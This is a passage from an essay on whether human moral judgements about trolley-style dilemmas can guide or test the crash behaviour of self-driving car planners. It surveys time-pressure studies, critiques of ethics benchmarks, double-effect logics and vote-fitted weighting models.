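Drivers who choose less consistently under time pressure may have the same values but fail to act on them. The clearest sign of this in Pucci and Gagliardi's review is a study of 32 drivers who had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Some had to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, while for others the alternative path was empty. More than a third of the drivers with an empty path failed to take it. Nobody prefers hitting five people to hitting no one, and eye tracking suggested a simpler explanation. The drivers glanced less to the left and right during the critical moments, so they may not have seen the empty path.

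Other studies in the review found that pressure changes people's choices as well as adding mistakes, but the effect varied. It made people less likely to minimise harm in one pair of experiments, and more likely to sacrifice themselves, especially for a child, in another.

Simulators are least convincing as tests of self-sacrifice, because participants who die in them are not harmed. In one driving study, about 70% of people were willing to die to save five to seven pedestrians, though none of the 15 participants in a much smaller study sacrificed themselves. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave people a choice with real consequences: they could earn real money by letting somebody else get a real shock. Participants were more willing to do so than people who only imagined the choice. If money is enough to make real choices differ from imagined ones,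 the 70% figure is probably a poor guide to what drivers would do with their own lives at stake.

### Ordinary choices in traffic

All these experiments involve crashes that few drivers will ever face. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević proposed in 2023 using virtual reality to study everyday driving instead, such as going slightly over the speed limit or running a red light. They argued that trolley dilemmas can't represent these low-stakes choices and leave out the driver's character.

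Their proposal builds on the agent–deed–consequence model, which says that people judge an event by combining three evaluations: whether the person is good or bad, whether the act is right or wrong, and whether things turn out well or badly. Researchers can vary each of these separately. In an example from the group, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school either brakes at a yellow light or runs a red one, and either arrives safely or causes an accident. This makes eight versions. The effect of character is the average rating of the four caring-parent versions minus the average rating of the four abusive-parent versions, and the same subtraction works for the deed and the consequence.

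Michael Pflanzer and colleagues have since tested the model on philosophers in *Morality on the road* (2025). The driver's character, the driver's respect for traffic rules and the outcome each affected how acceptable the philosophers found the behaviour. The study used written stories, so it doesn't show whether people would judge the same events differently in virtual reality.

It isn't obvious what would count as the agent when a computer is driving, because a planner has no character and the passenger's reasons for hurrying are not its own. The deed is easy to identify, since a car either runs the light or doesn't, but the consequence applies only partly, because a planner has to select an action before the outcome is known. A test that lowered the planner's score for an unlucky accident would penalize it for an outcome it couldn't have predicted.

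### Panic, reflection or neither

Sütfeld and colleagues argue that because moral judgement depends heavily on context, a car's ethics should match human decisions made in the same context. In a crash, that context includes having almost no time to decide. Yet they also count the effects of time pressure as a point in favour of algorithms. These positions are consistent only if the car should copy drivers who see the crash coming and have time to think about it, which real drivers rarely do.

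Keeling (2017), in a commentary on the paper, objected to this way of deciding how a car should distribute harm. As he describes it, the paper's argument starts from the claim that people's judgements depend on context and concludes that there is good reason to program cars to follow those judgements. That conclusion also requires a reason to think the judgements are worth following.

It is hard to find a reason for a planner to copy the choices drivers make in panic. Sütfeld and colleagues note that people usually forgive a driver who makes a bad choice in a crash because the driver had a fraction of a second and an incomplete view. A manufacturer has months to decide, and its choice will be repeated in every car it sells. What drivers do in two seconds is a useful baseline that a planner ought to beat.

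Reflection is a better guide, though it settles less than an engineer might hope. People who consider Switch and Footbridge together split into two groups, and the participants who judged it worse to drag the child's photo seem to have dragged it anyway. They may have failed to act on their own judgement, or, as Colman and colleagues suggest, people may consider more than what is permissible when they decide what to do. If so, a rule fitted to judgements of permissibility would leave out part of what people care about.

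The remaining option is to match neither judgement nor behaviour, and to use human answers only as a warning of how the public may react. The gap between the two matters much less for this purpose, because most people who hear about a crash will never have to make the car's decision, and what they would have done at the wheel is a poor guide to how they will judge it. Michał Białek and colleagues argued similarly, in another commentary on the mouse experiment, that few people ever face a choice like this but everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets largely accepted this point.

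## Arguments over whether moral judgements can validate a decision rule

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its planner gives the majority's answer in 95% of survey dilemmas. Whether this agreement shows that the planner decides well is a philosophical question that another survey won't settle. Philosophers have given several reasons to doubt that it does. Some of their arguments count only against fitting a rule to people's answers, while others also count against using those answers to test a rule.

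### Scoring a planner against a dilemma

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a way of scoring a system on it. For example, a benchmark might consist of labelled photographs and score a system by the share it labels correctly. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes researchers using moral dilemmas as benchmarks. If they use the Moral Machine, the dataset is the visitors' choices and the score is how closely a system's choices match them.

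LaCroix calls this a category mistake, because it treats a dilemma as the kind of thing that comes with an answer key. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A benchmark needs right answers to score against.
2. A moral dilemma has no right answer, by design.
3. In place of right answers, researchers use what most respondents said they preferred.
4. So a high score shows that a system agrees with the respondents, and doesn't show that it acts ethically.

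LaCroix holds that philosophers use thought experiments to provoke intuitions and then look for what explains them. The conclusion takes the form "if your intuitions are like this, then such-and-such a principle explains why". He compares the trolley problem to Edmund Gettier's 1963 cases about knowledge, in which people have a true and justified belief but, most philosophers feel, don't *know* what they believe. He thinks the success of these cases is better evidence about philosophers, who happen to share the feeling, than about knowledge.

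The claim that a score measures only agreement is hard to dispute. LaCroix's post on the Blog of the APA, *A Category Mistake*, distinguishes between the ethically correct decision in a given case, the decision most people would prefer, and the decision most survey respondents *say* they prefer. Survey data measure only the last. Stated and actual preferences can differ greatly, as the experiments with orphans' meals suggested, and Moral Machine visitors were mostly young men.

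The claim that dilemmas have no right answer is weaker. LaCroix sometimes says this and sometimes says that dilemmas are difficult by design, but a difficult question can still have an answer. Foot gave up the doctrine of double effect because making the hospital gas seemed wrong to her, and that counts against the doctrine only if making the gas is wrong. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that if we knew which moral theory was correct, we could use dilemmas to validate a system. So nobody has established the answers, which is a serious problem for a benchmark, but the problem is a lack of evidence rather than a category mistake.

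His argument also does not affect easy cases. Suppose there are five people in the lane, the shoulder is empty and the car can reach it safely. Under almost any moral theory, the car should leave its lane, so a planner that hits the five has failed. The answer is too obvious for philosophers to debate, which makes this a better test case than Switch.

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and the AI researcher Alexandra Sasha Luccioni go further than LaCroix's earlier work and argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. They say that anyone who builds one assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what people think. Philosophers dispute moral realism. Emotivists, for example, think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and can't be true or false, and error theorists think all such claims are false because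 there are no moral facts.

Someone who publishes an ethics benchmark has therefore taken a side in this dispute, probably without noticing. Such a benchmark may still be possible, since moral realism might be true. LaCroix and Luccioni say they take no position on moral realism, so they need another reason to call the benchmark impossible. They argue that driving has a "long tail" of situations too unusual for any dataset to cover, and that a mistake in one of them can kill. But every safety test is incomplete in this way, and an incomplete test can still expose a bad planner, even though it can't certify a good one. No set of photographs includes everything a pedestrian might wear, for example, but a detector that misses pedestrians in ordinary coats is clearly inadequate.

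They also consider the objection that perhaps a moral benchmark can do without moral facts, since a computer can learn to pick out pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures do exist. A benchmark could measure agreement with social conventions, which also exist, but it would not then be measuring ethics.

LaCroix grants that, for someone who denies that there are moral facts, survey data may be the closest available thing to a measure of ethical behaviour. He complains that researchers present the result as something else. He and Luccioni would rather talk about "values", because that prompts people to ask whose values they are. An engineer who accepts their criticism can still report that a planner agrees with 80% of American respondents, but not that it is 80% ethical.

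### What a road adds to a trolley case

Even if somebody established the right answer to every trolley case, it might not carry over to cars. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made this objection in 2016, and Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, goes back over it. Put as premises and a conclusion, the objection is:

1. A trolley case fixes the outcomes in advance, sets aside who is responsible, and asks one person to decide on the spot.
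2. The people who program a car have only probabilities, will have to answer for what it does, and decide long before any crash.
3. These differences affect what it is right to do.
4. So verdicts on trolley cases are a poor guide to how a car should crash.

Nyholm and Smids wrote that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". A risk of harm differs from a small harm because most people exposed to the risk are not hurt.

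Nyholm describes philosophy classes in which a student asks whether you'd go to prison for pushing the man off the bridge, and the teacher says to set that question aside. Nobody can set responsibility aside after a real crash. When a Google car hit a bus in 2016, the company admitted partial responsibility and promised to change the software.

The people at risk may also be partly to blame for the danger. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm have made this point. In trolley cases, everyone on the tracks is equally innocent, but if a reckless driver causes an emergency, it can seem fair for an autonomous car to put more of the risk on him than on someone who was careful.

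Planning ahead matters for a different reason. In 1996 Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose designers must program it either always to put speed first with dying patients, even if it runs over pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. They are choosing a policy for every future trip, before anyone knows who the patients or the pedestrians will be. The road case looks different from that position too. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people would have a five-in-six chance of being hit if the car stays in its lane, and a one-in-six chance if it steers onto the shoulder. The sums are the same in the variant, where the one person's body stops the car. Planning ahead therefore gives everyone a reason to want the swerve in both versions, and it puts pressure on the idea that a planner should rank one swerve below the other. (Real people don't have equal chances, of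 course. Someone who walks along the shoulder every day might see it differently.)

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter for the US National Academies, the philosophers John Basl and Jeff Behrends argue that these differences don't make trolley cases useless, because the missing details can be added. For example, a switch could have an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, and the case could specify the legal consequences for whoever pulls it. Meder and colleagues did something similar when they told survey participants the odds of a collision.

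This reply seems to me only partly right, because it supports the method but not the existing results. If people answer differently once they know the odds, their answers to the classic cases are of little use for specifying a car's behaviour, and researchers need to collect new ones.

Some of the philosophical work may carry over more directly than the survey results. Hübner and White (2018) argue in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable accident, whether or not anyone planned the reaction, so designers can't avoid the question of how it should react. According to Nyholm, Hübner and White find early trolley papers useful for distinguishing people already involved in a dangerous situation from people who aren't. The person on the shoulder in the road case is arguably uninvolved until the car steers that way.

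### Keeling's comparison with an ideal gas

Keeling (2019) gives the fullest defence of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. One objection he answers is that trolley cases are irrelevant because they concern choices in which somebody must be harmed, and cars won't face such choices. Keeling thinks cars might face them, but argues that the objection fails even if they never do, because it wrongly assumes that a type of case is relevant only if cars will meet it on the road.

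Keeling compares idealised cases to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts fairly well how many real gases behave. Keeling says an idealised case can similarly show how one feature of an action affects whether the action is permissible, and the same effect can hold in messier cases that share the feature.

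Keeling gives the example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If it accelerates into him, he'll die but the crowd will be safe. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If he's right, avoiding harm can't be the only thing that matters, since accelerating would cause fewer deaths. Whether the car does the harm or merely allows it also seems to matter.

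Keeling uses the motorcyclist example against Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, who had written that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. He reads them as saying that only harm bears on whether an action is permissible. But they called avoiding harm the main goal, not the only one, so they could probably accept his verdict on the motorcyclist without changing their position. The example still works against a planner that minimises only expected deaths.

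To the objection about risk, Keeling replies with the standard model of decision-making under uncertainty. The car should choose the action with the highest value on this sum:

value of an action = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Each c is the car's degree of belief that the world is a certain way, for instance that a pedestrian will step out. Each u is the moral value of what would happen in that world if the car took the action being evaluated. The sum has the same form as expected harm, except that u can also reflect how a harm came about. The expected value can't be calculated until these moral values are specified. Keeling argues that trolley cases help to settle what goes into u, while risk comes in through c.

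Suppose, for illustration, that braking leads to 1.5 expected deaths in the crowd, while accelerating has a 90% chance of killing the motorcyclist and saves everyone else. A planner that counts only deaths will accelerate, because 0.9 is less than 1.5. If its designers decide that killing someone is twice as bad as letting someone die, accelerating scores 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the planner brakes. With the same weighting, it would still accelerate if braking led to three expected deaths.

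The calculation needs a factor of two, but Keeling's cases show at most that killing is worse than letting die, not how much worse. Survey ratings don't help much either, because we can't work out from a gap of two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale how many deaths by omission are as bad as one killing.

It's also unclear how to fit an absolute rule into the model. If killing someone is infinitely bad, then so is any action with any chance of killing someone. Every option open to a moving car carries that risk, so the planner can't rank them. If killing is only finitely bad, enough lives will outweigh it, and the rule is no longer absolute. Trolley cases can't show what an absolutist should do about a one-in-a-million risk, because their outcomes are certain. Nyholm and Smids's point is therefore stronger than Keeling allows, at least for moral views that don't reduce to a weighted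 sum.

The comparison with gases is also weak in that physicists can learn how far to trust the ideal gas law by measuring the pressure of real gases, but no comparable measurement shows whether a real swerve was permissible. Keeling responds by putting the burden of proof on the sceptic, arguing that we should assume the lesson carries over unless there is good reason to think real collisions work in a radically different way. That is reasonable for a negative claim such as "harm isn't all that matters", which needs only one good counterexample. A positive rule for a planner has to hold in thousands of situations that no one has thought about, so the assumption is much riskier there.

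Keeling's defence also covers only reasoning about cases, not counting how many people favour each answer. Two years earlier, he had criticised Sütfeld and colleagues for drawing conclusions about how cars should behave from how people judge. Citing him in support of a survey benchmark is therefore a mistake.

### Ordinary driving

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks the whole debate looks in the wrong place. His argument, from 2018, goes roughly as follows:

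1. Cars deal with crossings, turns and other traffic all day, and rarely if ever have to choose whom to kill.
2. The way they handle ordinary situations affects everyone who uses the roads, so a city or a society has to agree on it.
3. The questions that most need an answer are the ones that affect everyone in this way.
4. So ordinary driving raises the hard moral questions, and extreme situations are a distraction.

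The first two premises are plausible, especially for a large fleet. Suppose a fleet drives over pedestrian crossings a billion times a year. If braking slightly later adds a one-in-50-million chance of killing somebody each time, it would kill about 20 more people a year. To lose 20 lives through bad trolley decisions, the fleet would have to choose between killing five people and killing one five times a year, and choose wrongly every time, killing four more people than necessary.

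Two other papers disagree about how much is left to decide if a car simply brakes. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car can know. If so, a car in working order, at least, doesn't have to choose between the lane and the shoulder. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, reply in effect that cars distribute risk among road users all the time, not only in emergencies, and that designers must still decide how they do so, even if "hitting the brakes" is an option.

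That distribution of risk is also why calling the idealised cases a "distraction" goes too far. Suppose a car moves half a metre to the left to give a cyclist more room, which brings it closer to an oncoming van. It has shifted some risk from the cyclist to the van driver. This is a small-scale version of Switch, and it is common in everyday driving. If it matters morally whether a car creates a risk or leaves one where it was, it matters here too, and the idealised cases may be a good way to find out whether it does.

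The *answers* to those cases don't help much with the cyclist, however. We can't tell from them how many seconds of delay are worth imposing on a passenger to cut a pedestrian's risk by one in a million. A rule fitted to dilemmas would therefore set that trade-off by guesswork, and a planner that matched the majority on every dilemma could still drive badly past a school.

Keeling also rejects a related objection, that trolley cases give a moral answer to a political question. According to this objection, a car's values should be a compromise among the people its behaviour affects, whichever moral theory is correct. This is an odd objection to bring against surveys, because it makes public opinion more important. It does count against treating a tally of votes as final, since people usually reach a compromise by talking to each other.

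### Optimists, pessimists and the training set

Basl and Behrends sort the debate into two camps. Trolley optimists hold that you can build a trolley case that resembles an accident, work out what should happen in it, and program the car to do the same. Some optimists would have philosophers supply the verdict, while others would take it from Moral Machine data. Trolley pessimists think this use of trolley cases is a mistake. Basl and Behrends are pessimists too, but they reject the usual reasons and offer their own, based on how learned systems work.

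To make a learned system behave a certain way in one kind of crash, a designer normally has to include crashes of that kind in its training data. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about how many to include. One wants half the data to be accidents because handling them correctly is so important. The other wants none, because accidents are rare and training for them could make the car worse at everyday driving or even get it into more accidents.

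Suppose both programmers accept the lesson many people draw from Switch, that it's better to save more lives. Invented figures show why they might still choose a planner that gets Switch wrong.

| Planner | Forced choices per year | What it does in each | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on ordinary driving | 2 | Hits the five | 10 |
| Trained heavily on accidents | 12 | Hits the one | 12 |

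The planner that fails every trolley test kills fewer people. A designer who chose it would be applying the principle correctly, to the whole design rather than to a single scene. I find this the most useful argument in the debate because it distinguishes accepting a principle on the strength of a case from making the car do what was judged right in that case, which optimists treat as the same thing.

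This argument's force depends on whether the trade-off is real, and Basl and Behrends say only that it *could* happen. They also rely on self-driving cars using machine learning "at the very least" to detect things. But if only the detection is learned and engineers write the planner by hand, they can add a rule for forced choices without retraining anything, so the two goals may not conflict.

The argument is also about training. Testing a trained planner doesn't change it, so finding out what it would do doesn't make the car worse. The argument does affect how to interpret the result. If a planner hits the five people, the engineer needs to explain why, and a good explanation might be that trying to fix the behaviour made ordinary driving worse.

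### Judgements that depend on muscle

The arguments so far would apply even if everybody's moral judgements were sound. Greene argues that some aren't. His method is to find out which features of a case people's judgements respond to, then ask whether those features ought to matter. If they ought to, the psychology can become a moral principle more or less as it stands. If not, people should trust the judgement less. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument, and for the Footbridge case it goes like this:

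1. People condemn a harm more when it comes from the agent's own muscles.
2. Whether a harm comes from the agent's muscles has no moral importance.
3. A judgement is no evidence about right and wrong to the extent that it depends on something with no moral importance.
4. So the extra condemnation of the push is no evidence that pushing is worse than opening a trapdoor.

The experiments with the pole and the trapdoor support the first premise. Doubts about whether the push would work don't explain much of the reaction. In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), a work in progress, Greene reports that adjusting for people's expectations shrinks the gap between Switch and Footbridge by only about 10%.

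For the second premise, Greene relies on the reader's own judgement. If a friend called you from the tracks to ask what to do, you probably wouldn't say that it depended on whether he had to flip a switch or push someone. Greene thinks the most promising explanation of the reaction to pushing is a kind of habit learning. People come to dislike types of action that have usually gone badly, and the dislike persists even when they know that this time is different. In one experiment, participants reacted badly to firing a gun at someone even though the gun was fake. A dislike of shoving people is generally good to have, but it may mislead in an unusual case.

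The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the science in arguments like this one does not support their moral conclusions. He said that such an argument either makes a bad inference from brain data to morality or relies on a moral intuition about which features matter, in which case the neuroscience is irrelevant. In the argument above, that intuition is that muscle force has no moral importance, which no brain scan could show.

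Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise, but denies that this makes the science idle. He compares research on juries:

- Juries' decisions in death-penalty cases are affected by the defendant's race.
- Juries ought to treat race as irrelevant.
- So some of their decisions are unfair.

The moral premise doesn't come from science, but the conclusion depends on the research. I think Greene has the better argument here. He concedes that his argument was never about brain scans in particular and that behavioural evidence would work just as well, but this concession makes no difference to an engineer.

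But the jury example also shows the limits of this conclusion. If juries treat similar defendants differently because of race, something has gone wrong, but the research doesn't establish whether the harsher or the milder sentences were right. Similarly, if muscle force is irrelevant in the footbridge case, the push and the trapdoor deserve the same verdict. You could become more lenient about the push, as Greene would like, or stricter about the trapdoor, as Thomson was about the wobbled handrail. Greene thinks that a better understanding of moral psychology favours judging actions by their consequences, but the irrelevance of muscle force alone isn't enough to establish this.

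### Being used as a means

Personal force comes from an agent's muscles, which cars lack, so no sensible test case for a planner would depend on it. A defender of the footbridge judgement can also say that it responds to the plan's use of a man's body to stop a trolley. LaCroix and Luccioni note that a follower of Kant would forbid pushing him because it treats a person as a means to an end. Using a person this way can also occur on a road, and it separates the plain road case from the variant.

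People respond only modestly to the use of harm as a means when nobody gets pushed, and their responses vary between such cases. Greene notes in a footnote that people judge a case he calls "collision alarm" differently from the trapdoor cases, although all of them involve harm as a means and none involves force.

Greene is also suspicious of this distinction, and suggests that it may reflect "the limitations of our cognitive architecture rather than a deep moral truth". This is harder to argue than his point about muscle force. Almost everyone agrees on reflection that muscle force doesn't matter morally, so Greene could rely on a premise his opponents already accepted. But many people who have thought carefully about using someone as a means believe that it does matter, and the idea goes back at least to Aquinas.

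If Greene is right about where the distinction comes from, people would draw it whether or not it mattered, so the fact that they draw it is poor evidence that it matters. That fact isn't evidence that the distinction doesn't matter either. Greene would need a moral argument to show that, and Berker's complaint has much more force here than it did against the claim about muscles. Anyone who wants a planner to respect the distinction also needs a moral argument and can't simply point to the survey. Thomson gave a moral argument against the distinction when she said that an extra stretch of track can't make a major moral difference.

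### Which uses survive

The arguments bear differently on the three things an engineer might do with a judgement.

| Argument | Fitting a rule to judgements | Testing a rule against them | Predicting public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas have no established answers | Fails without a separate defence of the answers | Fails for disputed cases, works for agreed ones | Unaffected |
| Roads involve risk, blame and planning | Fails for the classic cases | Needs cases that include these details | Weaker if the survey left them out |
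| Ordinary driving matters more | Fails, because dilemmas cover too little | A pass proves little | Unaffected for crashes |
| Training for crashes affects other driving | Fails if done one scene at a time | A failure needs investigating | Unaffected |
| Muscle force is irrelevant | Fails for the push | Fails for push against trapdoor | Unaffected |

Fitting a rule directly to dilemma answers does badly on every row of the table, and one or two of the arguments would be enough to reject it. Testing a rule does better than LaCroix suggests, provided the engineer chooses cases whose answers don't depend on a disputed theory. One such case is steering onto an empty shoulder. In another, two paths pose the same risks except that one also endangers an extra person, and the planner shouldn't choose that path without some other reason.

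The comparison between the plain road case and its variant is not a suitable test of a planner, because philosophers still disagree about the right answer. Scoring the two swerves equally is consistent with Thomson's view of the Loop case and Greene's view of consequences, while ranking the variant lower is consistent with Kantian views. Marking a planner wrong for either result would mean settling this dispute by majority opinion.

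Predicting public reaction requires no moral premise, and the Moral Machine researchers defended surveys partly because public acceptance is necessary. According to Nyholm, they argued that agreement among ethicists would be useless if citizens disliked the result and refused to use self-driving cars, which might one day be much safer than human drivers.

According to Nyholm, the philosopher John Harris objects to the whole survey approach because he thinks a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons. He is right if the survey is supposed to make the decision. But a manufacturer can run a survey without being bound by the results. If it learns that people will hate the safest braking rule, it can explain the rule before the first crash, when that is easier than it would be afterwards.

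## Turning the judgements into rules for a motion planner

People make moral judgements about whole stories, but a planner needs something it can compute for every candidate path, many times a second. Some researchers have tried to convert these judgements by writing the distinctions behind them as logical conditions, and others by fitting weights to millions of votes. Another approach starts from the risk to each road user and uses public opinion only to choose the settings.

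### Trees of acts and intentions

John Mikhail, who worked with Hauser on the web study of trolley cases, thinks people analyse an act much as they analyse a sentence, quickly and by rules they can't state. His account breaks the analysis into steps.

1. Put the events of the story in order of time.
2. Work out which events caused which.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
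4. Infer what the agent intended. Without evidence of a worse motive, assume he was aiming at the good effect. Whatever he did to reach it was a means, and anything else was a side effect.
5. Compare the result with prohibitions on hitting and killing people, and use the doctrine of double effect to decide on exceptions.

Mikhail draws the result of step 4 as a tree. The trunk runs from the agent's first movement to his goal, and side effects branch off it. In the plain road case, the trunk consists of turning the wheel, leaving the lane and missing the five. The collision with the person on the shoulder is a branch. In the variant, the trunk consists of turning the wheel, hitting the person, losing speed and stopping short of the five.

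The plan in the variant requires only the collision. The car would slow down just as well if the person survived, so the death could still count as a side effect. Mikhail avoids this problem by treating the blow as a serious wrong in its own right, and the blow is on the trunk of the act tree because it is the means of slowing the car.

A planner has a list of paths with a score for each, rather than a tree like this. If a path hits one person and misses five, the list doesn't record which of those events was the purpose of taking it. An engineer who wanted to use Mikhail's account would have to add a causal model and specify the car's goal.

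### Double effect in logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, judged Mikhail's treatment careful but not formal enough for a computer to run. They wrote their own version in a logic that can express what an agent knows, believes and intends. An action satisfies it if:

- no other rule forbids the action;
- the good it does exceeds the harm by more than a set amount;
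- the agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

To decide whether a harm is a means, the software deletes every statement about the people and things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the harm counts as a means. This is very close to Thomson's vanishing test for whether an agent is "using" someone.

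Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated a switch case and a push case, each with two people in danger instead of five. They scored a death as −1 and set the required margin at 0.5, so an act that saved two people and killed one did enough good. The switch case met every condition, and the push case met all but the last.

They also discuss the doctrine of triple effect, which Frances Kamm proposed for cases like Loop, where many people approve of an act that double effect forbids. Her doctrine allows a harm that serves as a means, provided the agent doesn't intend it. In this logic, that seems to mean dropping the last condition, which concerns means, and keeping the one about intention. But the push also met the condition about intention. The software derived the agent's intentions from a stated duty to save the two people, so the man's death could never count as intended. Without the condition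 about means, the rule would therefore permit the push as well as the act in Loop.

With that condition, the rule permits the plain swerve and forbids the variant. This matches people's ranking of Switch above Loop, but it also forbids something most of them would accept, since 72% of respondents in the 42-country survey chose to act in Loop. A strict prohibition can't represent the view that a harm is somewhat worse when it is a means to an end.

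Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel took a related approach in HERA, a program for robots. An engineer gives it a small model of causes and effects, with each outcome marked as good or bad, and it checks whether an action satisfies a chosen principle, such as double effect or a utilitarian rule. This makes it easy to see where two principles give different results for the same case, though someone still has to build the model.

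### What the logic would need from a car

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that their conditions could also check systems built in other ways, including neural networks, provided those systems reveal what they intend and what they regard as forbidden. They imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both act identically and hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and was aiming at it, so only the other satisfies the doctrine.

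This makes it hard to test a planner from the outside. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a complete black box can't be checked, and that a system's intentions can't simply be inferred from the quantity it maximises. Many learned planners are close to black boxes. An engineer could still test in a simulator whether the planner uses a person as a means, by keeping the chosen path fixed, deleting the person on the shoulder, and seeing whether the car still stops short of the five. This would show whether the path depends on hitting someone, which is probably the part of the doctrine that matters most on a road, but it wouldn't reveal the planner's intentions.

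Speed is another difficulty. A 2017 prototype took about 1.1 seconds to simulate the events of the switch case and another half second to check whether the harm was a means to the goal. A planner may have to compare hundreds of paths in a fraction of that time. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketched an algorithm to automate some of the proofs, but the underlying logic has no general procedure that is guaranteed to answer every question.

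The 2017 version also couldn't handle uncertainty. The same group proposed a way to do so in *Strength Factors* (2017), which attaches degrees of uncertainty to statements in this family of logics. That helps to represent a car's uncertain information, but an all-or-nothing condition still needs a cut-off. There might be a 2% chance that a swerve would save the five only because it hits someone, and the doctrine doesn't specify whether 2% is enough to forbid the swerve.

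### A price for each distinction

A rule can let a distinction make a harm worse without forbidding it, by adding a charge for each death of a certain kind. The example here is an illustration, and its numbers come from no study. An option's cost is its expected number of deaths, plus these charges:

- L for each death caused by redirecting something (the trolley, the car or, on the footbridge, the man);
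- M for each death of someone used as a means;
- F for each death caused by personal force.

Doing nothing costs 5 in all three trolley cases, because five people die and no charge applies. If the rule is to give the usual verdicts, the charges have to satisfy these conditions:

| Case | Cost of acting | Usual verdict | What the verdict requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 + L | Accept | L below 4 |
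| Loop | 1 + L + M | Accept | L + M below 4 |
| Footbridge | 1 + L + M + F | Reject | L + M + F above 4 |

The Loop and Footbridge rows can both hold only if F is above zero. If L is 0.5 and M is 1, for example, F has to be more than 2.5. F alone accounts for the difference between accepting Loop and rejecting the push in Footbridge, the case that people feel most strongly about. But F applies only to muscular force, which a car doesn't use, so the planner will never need it. A penalty for moving the victim into the threat's path could replace F, but a planner wouldn't need that either.

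The trolley cases constrain L and M only in that their sum must be less than 4. With a large enough F, an engineer could match all three verdicts by setting both L and M to 0, or by setting L to 3 and M to 0.9.

Even the inequality in the Footbridge row depends on the survey. In the 42-country survey, 51% chose to push, which would put L + M + F below 4. In the random American sample, 39% did, which would put the sum above 4.

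### Weights fitted to votes

More data might make the weights more precise. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Their system works in four steps.

1. **Collect** each person's choices between two outcomes.
2. **Learn** a set of weights for each person. Each outcome has 23 features, such as the number of girls, whether the group is inside the car and whether it is crossing legally. The weights turn these into a single score.
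3. **Average** everybody's weights into one set.
4. **Choose**, in an emergency, the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights.

In step 2, the link between scores and choices is

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. It does much the same work as the formula for a reward model.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that step 4 gives an acceptable election result. A wide class of voting rules, applied to the preferences that the averaged model implies, would place the highest-scoring option at least joint first. The car can therefore compute one weighted sum for each option, as it would with a hand-written cost function, instead of simulating a million votes in an emergency.

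The researchers tested the averaging on 3,000 dilemmas. The averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures show how little the averaging loses, but not whether the individual models captured people's judgements accurately, which the researchers say they couldn't check on the real data. In tests on simulated voters with 30 choices each, more than twice as many as Moral Machine visitors supplied, the learned weights led to the right winner 84.3% of the time.

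The more serious gap for a planner is that the features cover who would die and whether they were crossing legally, but not whether the car would have to swerve. If the same people would be hit, the system gives staying on course and swerving the same score. In terms of the illustration, Noothigattu and colleagues set L to zero before looking at the votes.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) dealt with the shortage of answers per person by modelling each person's weights as a variation on the weights of a group, such as a country. If most Danes in the sample want to spare children, the model initially predicts that a new Danish visitor will too, then adjusts as the visitor answers. The model also replaces the 20 characters with more general features such as "old" or "doctor", so it can use a choice about one character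 to help predict choices about others.

To test the model, the researchers took samples from 10,000 visitors who had each answered 13 dilemmas. They fitted it to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. Its predictions improved as the sample grew from four people to 128, and were more accurate than those of versions that ignored the group or treated everyone alike. The model also gave a fair idea of which dilemmas people found hard, since visitors took longer to answer those where it predicted a nearly even split.

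Kim and colleagues also leave swerving without a term of its own. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, put one in. They analysed about 15.2 million dilemmas in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In their combined model, a group's value is

value of a group = sum of its members' values + a penalty if saving it means swerving + a penalty if it is crossing illegally

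and the chance that a visitor saves a group depends on the difference between the two groups' values.

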